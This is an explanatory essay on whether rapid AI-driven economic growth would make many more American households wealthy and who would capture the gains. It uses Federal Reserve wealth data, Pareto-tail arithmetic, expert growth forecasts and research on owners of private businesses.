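# Would rapid AI-driven growth make many more households wealthy, and who would capture the gains?

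## What is a wealthy household, and what do wealthy households own?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might make economies grow much faster than they do today. That growth could make many people rich if the shares, homes and small firms they own rise in value along with output, but the few who own AI companies and other capital could take most of the gains. Michael Barr, who sits on the board of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, considered both possibilities in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026). He described one future in which AI becomes a cheap commodity that any start-up can buy and another in which a handful of firms dominate and the returns go mainly to their owners, but he declined to say which was more likely.

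People who argue about this often count different things, so the definitions do a lot of work. Most of the evidence is American.

### Growth, income and wealth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, and real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation. American real GDP grew by around 2½% a year between 2022 and 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026). "Rapid growth" means growth well above that pace. An economy grows when more people work or when productivity, the output from an hour of work, rises. People expect AI to affect growth through productivity.

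Everything an economy produces becomes someone's income, as wages for workers or as profit, interest or rent for owners. Income is what a household receives over a year. Net worth, or wealth, is what it owns minus what it owes at one moment. Liverance (2026), in *About 1 in 3 Families 55 and Older Is Worth $1 Million*, gives an invented but ordinary example of a 45-year-old with $560,000 in retirement accounts, $80,000 in savings and $380,000 of equity in her house. Her net worth of $1.02 million makes her a millionaire, but her assets outside the house would give her only about $2,100 a month if she withdrew 4% a year, a common rule of thumb for retirement. Paul Donovan, chief economist of the Swiss bank UBS, similarly told Lichtenberg (2026), in *America added more than 1,200 millionaires per day in 2025*, that people whose net worth has passed $1 million because of their house won't necessarily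 feel wealthier if their income hasn't changed.

A household makes a paper gain when something it owns goes up in price, and realises the gain when it sells. Wealth figures include the paper gain immediately, but most income figures include it only after the sale, so income can fall while wealth rises. Between the Fed's 2022 and 2025 surveys, mean income in the top tenth of American families fell by 14%, while median net worth among the tenth of families with the highest usual income rose by 31%, to about $3.7 million. Bureaucracy Times' *The Fed Calls Wealth Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own Tables Disagree* (2026) gives a plausible explanation. The 2022 survey asked about income in 2021, when Americans realised more capital gains than in any year since at least 1979, so the comparison starts from a peak. On this account, rich families' incomes fell because they had sold less by 2024,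 not because they had become poorer.

### Counting the rich and measuring their share

Unless another threshold is named, a "wealthy household" here has a net worth of at least $5 million, the line the economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick draw for "rich." That is about twice what a family needs to enter the top tenth and less than a third of what it needs to enter the top 1%, which the Urban Institute's *Nine Charts About Wealth Inequality in America* (2026) puts at $16.3 million.

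One can judge whether growth is making people rich by counting the households above the line or by measuring the top group's share of all wealth. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions. Three growth scenarios for ten hypothetical households, one with $60 million and nine with $4 million each, illustrate this.

| | Top household | Each of the other nine | Households with $5m or more | Top household's share of wealth |
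|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before growth | $60m | $4m | 1 | 63% |
| All gain, the nine fastest | $66m | $6m | 10 | 55% |
| All gain, the top fastest | $246m | $6m | 10 | 82% |
| Only the top gains | $120m | $4m | 1 | 77% |

When the nine gain fastest, the number of wealthy households jumps from one to ten and the top share falls. When the top household gains fastest, the same ten households end up wealthy and one of them owns four-fifths of everything, so the hope and the fear come true together. The United States had a mild version of that in 2025. UBS estimates that the country gained 441,078 millionaires that year, while the top 1% raised their share of wealth from 30.8% in the first quarter to 31.7% in the third, according to FRED's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*. (FRED is the data library of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.)

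A fixed dollar threshold also gets easier to cross as prices rise, as Donovan told Lichtenberg. US consumer prices rose by an average of 3.6% a year between the last two Fed surveys, so $1 million in 2025 bought roughly what $900,000 had bought in 2022. The wealth of some new millionaires only kept up with inflation.

### Where the figures come from

Most American wealth figures are based on the Survey of Consumer Finances, which the Fed has run every three years in its modern form since 1989. The 2025 survey, published in October 2026, is based on interviews with 4,367 families. According to *Defining top wealth and income thresholds for U.S. tax policy* (Clemens 2026), researchers trust the survey because interviewers sometimes spend hours going through a family's records, and because the Fed uses tax data to select extra wealthy families, enough to describe the top 1% and even the top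 0.1%. The survey does not reach the very richest, so researchers often add the Forbes list of the 400 wealthiest Americans. Small changes between surveys can be noise. Median net worth rose from $211,100 in 2022 to $215,900 in 2025, and Bureaucracy Times calculates that this rise is less than half of its own standard error.

The Fed's quarterly Distributional Financial Accounts cover the years between surveys. According to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*, staff use the survey to work out what share of each kind of asset and debt each wealth group holds, then apply those shares to the national totals. They interpolate between surveys and use a statistical model to extrapolate beyond the latest one. The June 2026 release came out four months before the 2025 survey, so its figures for late 2025 and early 2026 are projected from 2022. These figures are good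 for totals, such as the value of all stocks, but weaker on whether ownership of those stocks has shifted.

Economists also estimate wealth from tax records. If bonds pay 5%, a taxpayer who reports $200 of interest probably owns $4,000 of bonds. Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman used this method to estimate American wealth back to 1913, at first assuming that rich and poor investors earn similar returns. Matthew Smith, Zidar and Zwick found that the rich earn higher returns, which lowers the estimate of their wealth, because $1 of interest implies $25 of principal at 4% but only $20 at 5%. Saez and Zucman later revised their method, and Clemens reports that the two teams now mostly agree on the thresholds for the top 1% and top 0.1% in 2016, though they still differ about the top 0.01%. Both teams split a couple's wealth equally between the spouses and rank about 240 million adults, while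 the Fed's survey ranks 131 million households, so the tax-based threshold for the top 1% is far lower than the survey's.

The millionaire counts that make headlines come from banks and consultancies. UBS counts individual adults. Capgemini, a consulting firm, counts people with at least $1 million to invest, excluding the home they live in. *The U.S. is minting more millionaires than ever. Here's why* (Picchi, 2026) covers Capgemini's 2026 report. A couple with $1.5 million between them is one millionaire household in the Fed's survey, but adds no millionaires to a count that splits their wealth equally between them.

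### How many households pass each line

*$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* (Liverance, 2026) calculates that 21.5% of American families had a net worth of $1 million or more in the 2025 survey. The country has about 136 million households, so that is roughly 29 million. UBS, which counts adults rather than households, estimated a little over 23.6 million millionaires at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Ends 2025 With 441,078 More Millionaires, UBS Estimates* (2026). Older families are much more likely to have $1 million. Only 1.7% of families under 35 do, compared with 23.6% of those aged 45 to 54 and about a third of those over 55.

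*The Everywhere Millionaire*, a book by Zidar and Zwick, counts nearly five million households with at least $5 million, more than two million with at least $10 million, and around 65,000 with at least $100 million (quoted in Carlson 2026, *The Rich Are Getting Richer. So Is Everyone Else*). *The Number of Americans Worth Tens of Millions Has Exploded* (Small 2026) reports a competing set of counts from the Wall Street Journal. Clemens gives two more counts from the 2022 survey and cites two tallies of billionaires.

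| Net worth of at least | US households | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | about 29 million | 2025 Fed survey, via Liverance |
| $5 million | nearly 5 million | Zidar and Zwick, via Carlson |
| $10 million | over 2 million | Zidar and Zwick, via Carlson |
| $30 million | about 430,000 | Wall Street Journal, via Small |
| $50 million | about 183,000 | 2022 Fed survey, via Clemens |
| $100 million | 65,000 to 74,000 | Zidar and Zwick; Wall Street Journal |
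| $250 million | about 16,000 | 2022 Fed survey, via Clemens |
| $1 billion | 959 to 1,135 | Forbes and Altrata tallies, via Clemens |

Although these numbers come from different sources, most of them fit a single curve. Raising the threshold from $10 million to $100 million cuts the number of households by a factor of about 31. In what economists call a Pareto tail, multiplying the threshold by a given factor always divides the number of households by roughly the same amount. The number above a threshold w is proportional to w^(−a), and a factor of 31 for each tenfold step means that a is about 1.5. Starting from two million households at $10 million, this curve predicts about 180,000 at $50 million and about 16,500 at $250 million, almost exactly what Clemens found in the survey. But it predicts about twice as many billionaires as either tally.

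The Zidar and Zwick counts are probably a little old, since they date their description of the $5 million group, the top 4% of households, to 2022. In the 2025 survey, the top tenth started at $2.54 million and the top 1% at $16.3 million. If the number of households falls off smoothly between those two points, about 4.3% of them, or close to six million, had $5 million or more in 2025, and about 2.5 million had $10 million or more. Because these estimates are interpolated from only two points, the first supports nothing more precise than "somewhat above five million".

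### Who holds what share

The Fed's accounts divide households into groups by wealth. The shares below are for the third quarter of 2025. The figures for groups below the top 1% come from Wealth in America, an anonymous website that reprints the Fed's series. Each average is the group's wealth divided by its number of households.

| Group | Households | Share of wealth | Average wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
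| Top 0.1% | 136,000 | about 14% | about $180 million |
| Top 1% (including the top 0.1%) | 1.4 million | 31.7% | about $40 million |
| Next 9% | 12 million | 36.4% | about $5 million |
| Next 40% | 55 million | 29.4% | about $930,000 |
| Bottom half | 68 million | 2.5% | about $63,000 |

The top 1% hold about as much wealth as the bottom 90% combined. CBS News reported that the top 1%'s share was the highest since the Fed's series began in 1989.

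The top tenth of households holds 68% of wealth, made up of 31.7% for the top 1% and 36.4% for the next 9%. FRED's dollar series give about the same share. *Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* shows $54.5 trillion for the third quarter of 2025 and *Net Worth Held by the 90th to 99th Wealth Percentiles* shows $63.0 trillion, out of a total of about $172 trillion. A forecasting study by Ezra Karger and co-authors puts the share at 71.2%, and Barr's speech puts it at 59%. Barr's figure looks like a slip, or a number from some other ranking. His footnote cites the same accounts that give 68%, and his other numbers, 15% for the top 0.1% and under 3% for the bottom half, agree with them. But a 59% share would leave about 38% of wealth for the households between the middle and the top tenth, who hold 29% in the accounts.

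Different definitions of wealth could explain the small gap between 68% and 71.2%. One candidate is traditional pension benefits that employers have promised but not funded. The Fed counts them as wealth, while Saez and Zucman exclude them because no assets back them. Ordinary workers hold most of these benefits, so excluding them raises the top tenth's share. For example, if they made up 5% of all wealth and the top tenth held a third of them, excluding them would raise the top tenth's share from 68% to about 70%.

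The Gini coefficient summarizes the whole distribution in a single number. If L(p) is the share of all wealth that the poorest fraction p of households own, the coefficient is G = 1 − 2∫L(p)dp, with the integral running from 0 to 1. G is zero when every household owns the same amount, since L(p) then equals p, and close to one when a single household owns everything. Joining a few points on the curve L(p) with straight lines gives a lower bound for G, because it ignores inequality within each group. For American wealth the points are L(0.5) = 0.025, L(0.9) = 0.319 and L(0.99) = 0.683. The area under the lines is about 0.129, so the Gini coefficient is at least 0.74.

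The same method gives at least 0.39 for income, using the Census figures in Barr's speech (the top fifth of households receive 52% of income and the bottom fifth 3%). For shares held outside retirement accounts, it gives at least 0.83. The true values are all higher because there is also much inequality within each group.

### What each group owns

When company profits rise, the companies' owners gain first, so what a household owns matters as much as how much it owns. Shares now make up a larger part of American household wealth than at the peak of the internet boom in 2000 (about 27%) or in 2021 (about 30%), according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026).

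The top tenth of households own 88% of the shares and mutual funds that households hold outside pensions and retirement accounts, Liverance reports from the Fed's accounts for the second quarter of 2026. The next 40% own 11% and the bottom half 0.6%. When shares inside retirement accounts are included, the top tenth own about 82%. Retirement money is spread far more widely than other financial wealth. The top 0.1% of households hold about 14% of all wealth but only 1.2% of the money in 401(k)s and similar accounts, according to FRED's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%*.

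The 88% includes shares in unlisted companies, so headlines that call it a share of "the stock market", as they usually do, are not quite right. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* page explains that "corporate equities" covers companies with no stock exchange listing, so a family firm organised as a corporation is counted with Nvidia. In June 2026 the Fed renamed its separate "private businesses" category "unincorporated businesses" to make this clear. The accounts therefore can't show how much of the top's wealth is in listed shares and how much is in private companies. FRED's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* puts the group's holdings at $13.3 trillion in early 2026. That is a little over half of the $25.1 trillion reported in FRED's *Net Worth Held by the Top 0.1%*. Small, also using Fed data, puts the share held in equities, funds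 and unincorporated businesses together at nearly 72%.

For households further down the wealth distribution, the home is the main asset. Median net worth for families aged 45 to 54 is $254,700 with the home and $103,500 without it. Higher profits do little, at least directly, to raise a home's value, and owners can't spend that value without selling, borrowing or moving. The bottom half of households hold $3.4 trillion in financial assets according to FRED's *Financial Assets Held by the Bottom 50%*, or about $50,000 a household, but almost none of that is shares outside a retirement account.

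If rising profits added $1 trillion to the value of the equities that households hold outside retirement accounts, and every group's holdings rose in the same proportion, the top tenth of households would gain $880 billion, or about $64,000 each. The next 40% would gain about $2,000 each, and the bottom half about $90 each.

That sum treats all companies alike, but AI could easily raise the profits of some while ruining others. Zidar and Zwick write that most wealthy households own a private business, meaning a company whose shares do not trade on an exchange, as do three-quarters of households with $10 million and nearly all of those with $100 million. They call the wealthy owners of such firms Main Street millionaires and count about three million of them among the nearly five million households with more than $5 million. Carlson lists car dealers, dentists, accountants, contractors and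 beverage distributors among their trades. The number of wealthy households therefore depends on the profits of firms like these, as well as on the share prices of the companies that build AI.

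## Would faster growth by itself make more households wealthy?

Faster growth would make many more households wealthy if it raised everyone's net worth in the same proportion. In that case, 10% annual growth would in a decade roughly quadruple the number of American households with more than $10 million. If all the gains went to the richest 0.1%, that number would not change, because those households already have more than $10 million. Most forecasts fall between these cases, but they are forecasts of GDP, and household wealth may not grow at the same rate.

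### If every fortune grows at the same rate

Suppose growth multiplies everyone's net worth by the same factor g. A household then ends up above a threshold w if it started above w/g. In the Pareto tail, the number of households above w is proportional to w^(−a), so the number that started above w/g is

N(w/g) = g^a × N(w).

The number of households above any fixed wealth threshold therefore grows by a factor of g^a. Since a is greater than 1, this number grows faster than wealth.

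Zidar and Zwick's figures of about five million households with wealth above $5 million and two million above $10 million imply that the exponent a is log(5/2)/log(2), or about 1.3, between those two thresholds. Between $10 million and $100 million, a is about 1.5. It is smaller at lower wealth levels because the curve flattens as it approaches ordinary households.

If a = 1.5 and wealth grows 10% a year for ten years, wealth multiplies by 1.1^10 = 2.59, and the number of households above $10 million multiplies by 2.59^1.5, or about 4.2. Two million such households would become more than eight million. At 2% growth, wealth multiplies by 1.22 and the number of households by 1.35, so two million would become 2.7 million. If a = 1.3, the number of households multiplies by 3.5 at 10% growth and by 1.3 at 2%.

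The formula overstates the effect at the $5 million line. A household with $1.93 million today would reach $5 million after ten years of 10% growth, but the Pareto curve doesn't describe households with that little wealth. Interpolating in the Fed's 2025 survey gives about 17 million households with at least $1.93 million, or one in eight. That is about three times the five to six million that have $5 million now. A couple with $2 million in a house and retirement accounts would reach $5 million without saving any more.

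Even growth leaves inequality exactly where it was, with 68% of all wealth in the hands of the top tenth.

### If the gains are uneven

American households own about $172 trillion, and ten years of 10% annual growth would add about $274 trillion. If all of that gain went to the top 0.1%, about 136,000 households, the number of households above $5 million or $10 million would stay the same, because each of those 136,000 already held more than $45 million in 2022. Their average wealth would rise from about $180 million to about $2.2 billion, and the share of wealth held by the wealthiest 10% of households would rise from 68% to 88%.

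In a middle case, households gain in proportion to the shares they own. The top tenth of households own about 82% of shares, including those in retirement accounts, so they would receive about $225 trillion and their share of wealth would reach 77%. The other 90% would receive $49 trillion, which would raise their total wealth by 90%, compared with 159% if all households gained in proportion to their existing wealth. Many households in this group would get nothing, since 42% of Americans held no stock in 2022, according to the economist Philip Trammell in *Capital in the 22nd Century*.

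The number of households above $10 million could still rise almost as much as it would if everyone's wealth grew at the same rate, even if gains go to households in proportion to the stock they own. In that case, a household with the national average fraction of its wealth in stock would still see its wealth multiply by 2.59, while one with half that fraction would see it multiply by 1.8. The number above $10 million would therefore multiply by between 2.4 and 4.2, depending on how much of their wealth households with $4 million to $10 million hold in stock. I expect them to be close to the average, because the top tenth as a whole is only somewhat above it, even including the very richest, who are far above it.

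| Who gets the gain from ten years of 10% growth | Households above $10m | Top tenth's share of wealth | Total wealth of the other 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in proportion to wealth | 4.2 times as many | 68% | 2.6 times as much |
| Shareholders, in proportion to shares | 2.4 to 4.2 times as many | 77% | 1.9 times as much |
| The top 0.1% only | unchanged | 88% | unchanged |

In the middle case, millions of households could pass $10 million while nine-tenths of the country received less than a fifth of the new wealth.

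Even that may overstate what ordinary shareholders would gain. Companies often grow fastest while they are still private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Trammell reports that private firms' part of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. He attributes the rise mostly to the growing importance of intangible assets such as proprietary technology. Small investors can't easily judge what these assets are worth, so they offer less for the shares than a large investor who can investigate. But listed companies own stakes in private ones, as Microsoft does in OpenAI, so people with index funds get some of this growth indirectly.

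### Why wealth might not follow GDP

The sums above treat 10% growth in GDP as if it meant 10% growth in wealth. But wealth is a set of prices, and the price of a share is what buyers will pay now for income later. If a share will pay a dividend D next year, dividends grow at a rate x for ever and investors require a return r, then the share is worth

P = D / (r − x).

Faster growth raises x, which pushes the price up. It probably also raises r, because people who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, so borrowers and companies have to offer them a higher return. A standard textbook rule is r = d + c·x, where d measures impatience and c measures how strongly people prefer to keep their spending even over time.

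Suppose d is 2% and c is 2. When the economy and dividends grow at 2%, investors require a 6% return and a share is worth 25 times its dividend. When growth rises to 5%, investors require 12% and a share is worth about 14 times its dividend. Share prices would fall by 43% on news of the faster growth. They would then grow at 5% along with dividends, but would take about 19 years to reach the level they would have had at 2% growth. If c is 1, faster dividend growth and the higher required return cancel out, and if c is below 1, faster growth raises prices. Economists disagree about the value of c, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The example holds the profit share of GDP fixed. If AI raised that share, dividends would outpace GDP for a while.

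Trammell also warns, citing Chow and colleagues (2025), that stock prices may fall while the dividends on an index fund rise. He considers the dividends more relevant, which is reasonable for someone interested in income, but the number of households worth more than $5 million depends on stock prices.

AI could also push up interest rates because firms that use more AI need more capital. According to *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the effect depends on timing. In the long run firms can always build more machines, so the return on capital settles back to its usual level and, in standard models, the productivity gains go to wages. Between now and 2030 the supply of capital adjusts slowly, so owners earn a higher return. This helps people who already own scarce data centres or are about to invest, but hurts holders of assets that pay a fixed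 sum. A bond that pays $50 a year for ever is worth $1,000 when the interest rate is 5% and $625 when it is 8%.

Inflation distorts the count in the opposite direction. Growth forecasts are usually for real GDP, so the wealth threshold has to rise with prices. If prices kept rising by 3.6% a year and nobody got any richer in real terms, the number of households above an unadjusted $10 million threshold would be 70% higher after ten years.

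An average price index also misses that some things stay scarce however productive the economy becomes. If every fortune doubles, owners of beachfront houses can charge twice as much because there are no more of those houses than before. Trammell expects the very rich to bid up the most beautiful beaches and ignore the single-family homes around Kansas City. This matters for ordinary families because real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans. He argues that the value of a typical house comes mostly from the building and from being near other people, and little from the land. The price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

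Trammell describes a world in which machines do all the work, so his argument is weaker for the next decade or two. As long as people still have jobs in cities, higher incomes should raise what they will pay to live there. But homeowners with few shares can't count on their wealth rising as fast as GDP.

### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed forecasts of how AI will affect American growth and wealth. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 researchers on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Most of the invited experts did not take part, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those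 invited, so the researchers reweighted the economists' answers to correct for this. They mostly report results for the AI company staff and policy researchers together, as "AI experts".

Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can write literature reviews like a good PhD student and handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
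- In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, robots wash dishes as fast as people, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios describe what AI can do, and firms might take much longer to use it. "Rapid" therefore refers to AI progress, and respondents had to work out how that progress would affect growth.

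On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Taking all possibilities together, their median forecast was growth of 2.5% a year, both for the years to 2030 and the late 2040s. That is a little above the roughly 2% that most official and private forecasters expect for the next few years. Their forecasts for the rapid scenario were only a little higher.

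| Group | Chance of rapid AI progress | Growth a year, 2025–2029, if it happens | Growth a year, 2045–2049, if it happens | Top tenth's share of wealth in 2050, if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 80% |
| AI experts | 16% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 80% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 75% |
| General public | 18% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 80% |

For comparison, American growth averaged about 4% a year between 1951 and 1973, though the population was growing faster then. In the rapid scenario, the economists expect the share of adults who are working or looking for work to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050. The researchers attribute about ten million of the lost jobs to AI.

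The economists expect the top tenth's share of wealth to rise with or without rapid AI progress. The share was 71.2% in 2023 by the study's measure, and their median forecast is 73.2% in 2030 and 75% in 2050. With rapid AI progress, they expect 75% in 2030 and 80% in 2050. The share was last that high in 1939, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the paper.

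The economists expected machines that beat people at most tasks to add only about one percentage point to growth, most often because the benefits of new technologies take time to arrive. Electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to show up in productivity figures. Others pointed to shortages of power and chips, the years it takes to build data centres, an ageing population and lower immigration. Some thought that mass departures from work or political unrest could slow the economy.

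The explanations for the wealth forecast mostly concerned capital replacing labour and the ownership of AI systems, but one economist thought that competition between AI companies could pass most of the benefit to users, which would spread it widely. Another argued that the distribution of wealth depends mainly on taxes and other policies, and that rapid AI progress might make redistribution easier because growth would make it feel less costly.

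The answers behind these medians vary widely. Under rapid AI progress, the economists' typical 80% interval for annual growth in the late 2040s is 1% to 7%. Their typical interval for the top tenth's share of wealth runs from about 70%, lower than today, to 85%. A quarter of the AI experts gave a best guess of 10% growth or more.

The medians may be too low. The researchers displayed historical data prominently next to the questions, which they acknowledge may have anchored people to the past. Opinions about AI have also been changing. In February 2026 a separate expert panel answered a shorter version of the survey, and its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% for the median economist in the main study. But the panel's growth forecasts for that scenario were similar to the main study's, at 3.0% for the years to 2030 and 4.0% for the late 2040s.

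### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

Cunningham (2025) reviewed published estimates in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* and concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They imagined drawing a scenario at random, then a forecaster, then an outcome from the range that forecaster considers possible, and measured how much each step adds to the total variance.

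About 79% of the variance in the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 comes from each economist's own uncertainty within a given scenario. Another 16% comes from economists expecting different growth in the same scenario. Only 0.3% comes from disagreement about which scenario will happen, and the rest comes from each economist's own uncertainty about the scenario. The pattern is similar for the top tenth's share of wealth in 2050. Disagreement within a scenario accounts for 19% of that variance and disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 0.1%, so these economists would still disagree about how wealth will be distributed even if they knew exactly how capable AI will be in 2030.

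I don't think this refutes Cunningham. Disagreement about which scenario will happen matters only to the extent that growth differs between the scenarios, and most of these economists expect growth of 2% in the slow scenario and a little over 3% in the rapid one. Karger and colleagues illustrate their method with two invented forecasters who expect 6% to 8% growth with rapid AI progress and about 2% otherwise. In that example, differences between the scenarios account for 89% of the variance. For someone who expects advanced AI to cause explosive growth, the speed of AI progress is the main question.

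The scenarios are also broad, so two respondents considering the rapid scenario may have pictured quite different AI systems, in which case some of their disagreement about economics was about AI. The researchers accept this but think the effect is small, because respondents' written explanations described fairly similar kinds of AI.

### What the forecasts imply for the other 90%

Karger and colleagues did not ask how many households would be wealthy, but their figures allow a rough calculation of what would happen to everyone outside the top tenth.

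If the top tenth's share of wealth rises from 71.2% to 80%, the share of the other 90% falls from 28.8% to 20%. Total wealth must then grow by 44% (28.8/20 = 1.44) for the other 90% to hold as much as they do now. If wealth grows in line with GDP, and GDP grows at 3.5% a year for 25 years, total wealth multiplies by 2.36. The other 90% would then hold 64% more than they do today, despite their smaller share.

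The same sum for the other scenarios, using the economists' median forecasts for 2050, gives a less cheerful comparison.

| Scenario | Growth a year | Top tenth's share in 2050 | Rise in wealth, other 90% | Rise in wealth, top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 2.0% | 73.1% | 53% | 68% |
| All possibilities together | 2.5% | 75% | 61% | 95% |
| Moderate AI progress | 2.8% | 75% | 73% | 110% |
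| Rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 80% | 64% | 166% |

The bottom 90% gain about the same amount in every row. In the rapid scenario, the economy is more than a quarter larger by 2050 than in the forecast for all possibilities together, and nearly all of the extra wealth belongs to the top tenth. The bottom 90% gain the most in the moderate scenario, although I wouldn't read much into a difference of nine percentage points calculated from rounded medians.

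The calculation has other weaknesses. It combines the median answers to two separate questions, and possibly no economist holds both views. It assumes that wealth grows in line with GDP, which may not happen. It describes groups, and their members change as people age, inherit and build businesses. The gain per household would be smaller than the table suggests if the number of households keeps growing.

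The economists also expect median household income to rise only 24% under rapid AI progress, from $80,610 in 2023 to $100,000 in 2050 after adjusting for inflation, while GDP more than doubles. They expect workers' share of national income to fall from about 55% to 45%, and the AI experts expect it to fall to 40%.

The number of wealthy households would probably still rise a lot. If the top tenth's gains were spread in proportion to their existing wealth, the Pareto formula implies that 3.6 to 4.3 times as many households would have more than $10 million in 2050 under rapid AI progress, compared with 2.4 to 2.7 times as many under the forecast that covers all possibilities. Both figures would be much lower if the gains went mainly to the richest households in the top tenth, and the survey had no question about how gains would be divided within that group.

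### How fast could growth be?

Nobody has good evidence on how much growth advanced AI would cause, and published figures differ widely. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American productivity by a total of 0.71% over ten years, while Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, has described scenarios in which GDP grows by 18% a year. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* attributes part of the difference to which jobs each economist expects AI to automate.

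Other estimates fall in between. Cunningham lists two forecasts from 2023, one by Goldman Sachs that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth and one by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek that it would add 2.8. Added to normal growth of 2% to 2.5%, these would give about 3.5% to 5.3% a year, close to what the economists and AI experts in Karger's survey expect if AI progress is rapid.

Korinek and colleagues tried to make such views comparable in a September 2026 paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. Their model projects GDP and wages from assumptions about how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it and how much it improves each task. GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one and 32% higher in the extreme one, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy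 is growing by 15% a year. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what they expect from AI, and the median answers, used as inputs to the model, gave results close to the substantial scenario. If household wealth rose in proportion to GDP, the number of households above $10 million in 2030 would be about 2%, 13% or 52% higher than without AI in the three scenarios.

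Even the extreme scenario includes no rapid progress in robotics, and physical work limits how much AI can speed up research. Some economists think that removing those limits would make growth explosive, because machines that can do all kinds of work, including research, could produce more and better machines, and each round would speed up the next. Tom Davidson, in a 2021 report, discussed growth of around 30% a year by this route. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of growth far above historical rates by 2100 at about half, if AI that can broadly replace human labour arrives. No group in Karger's survey had a median forecast near 30%. Several of the economists surveyed pointed out that no developed country has ever sustained double-digit growth, and that China's long run of fast growth began when it was poor.

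The table shows the effect of each growth rate after ten years if every household's wealth grew as fast as the economy. The figures in the last two rows come from the 2025 Fed survey because the households that would pass $10 million are too far down today's wealth distribution for the Pareto formula to work.

| Growth a year | Who has it in mind | Net worth needed today to reach $10m in ten years | Number of households above $10m |
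|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Most official forecasters, for the next few years | $8.2 million | 1.3 times as many |
| 3.5% | Karger's economists, with rapid AI progress | $7.1 million | 1.6 to 1.7 times |
| 5.3% | Karger's AI experts, with rapid AI progress | $6.0 million | 2.0 to 2.2 times |
| 10% | A quarter of those AI experts, at least | $3.9 million | 3.5 to 4.2 times |
| 15% | Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario | $2.5 million | about 6 times |
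| 30% | Davidson | $725,000 | more than 10 times |

If every fortune grew as fast as the economy, today's millionaires would all have more than $10 million after a decade of 30% annual growth. But the faster the growth, the less believable that assumption is. Growth of 15% or 30% a year would require machines to do much of the work that people now do for wages, and most households have little besides a home and their wages.

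## How do owners of ordinary businesses become rich?

The United States has about three million "Main Street millionaires", wealthy owners of private businesses such as car dealerships and dental practices. They are the best evidence that large fortunes can spread beyond a few technology founders, but they make up only about one American household in 45.

Main Street millionaires have an average wealth of about $25 million, according to a passage from *The Everywhere Millionaire* that Carlson quotes. *The American Dream isn't what you think it is* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Zwick's estimate that they hold 13 times the wealth of the Forbes 400. For each person on the Forbes list, more than 4,000 owners of private businesses have at least $10 million. That makes about 1.6 million such owners, so nearly half of the Main Street millionaires have between $5 million and $10 million, and a much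 richer minority pulls up the average. *The Millionaire Next Door* (O'Neal, 2026), a review of *The Everywhere Millionaire*, counts 25 rich car dealers for each member of the Forbes 400.

These owners live mostly in mid-sized cities rather than Manhattan or Palo Alto. Lichtenberg also gives a narrower definition than the one Carlson quotes. It covers only people who get most of their income from a single closely held business, so the figure of three million may not fit both.

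### How tax records revealed the owners

Zidar told Princeton (2026) that in 2014 the US Treasury asked him, Zwick and the economist Danny Yagan how much tax the owners of private businesses pay. The tax authority kept personal and business returns in separate systems, so nobody could see which people received which firm's profits.

Most American private firms are pass-throughs, which pay no tax on their profits, and their owners report their shares of the profit on their own tax returns. Each year the firm files a form stating each owner's share. In *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century*, Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2019) matched those forms to the owners' personal returns and the workers' wage records. Their data cover 11 million firms and almost 23 million owners between 2001 and 2014. The data leave out ordinary corporations, which file no such forms. That excludes start-ups with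 venture capital, because they can't use the most common pass-through structure.

In 2014, 84% of the people in the top 0.1% by income received pass-through profit. Together they received $264 billion of it, eight times what the 10,700 best-known executives of listed companies earned. Law was the most profitable trade, followed closely by investment firms such as hedge funds and private equity. The mix of trades changes with owners' income, as the table shows for S corporations, the pass-through form most incorporated family firms use.

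| Trade | Profits to owners in the top 1% but below the top 0.1% | Profits to owners in the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' practices | $9.1 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Dentists | $4.3 billion | under $2 billion |
| Specialist building contractors | $3.9 billion | $3.1 billion |
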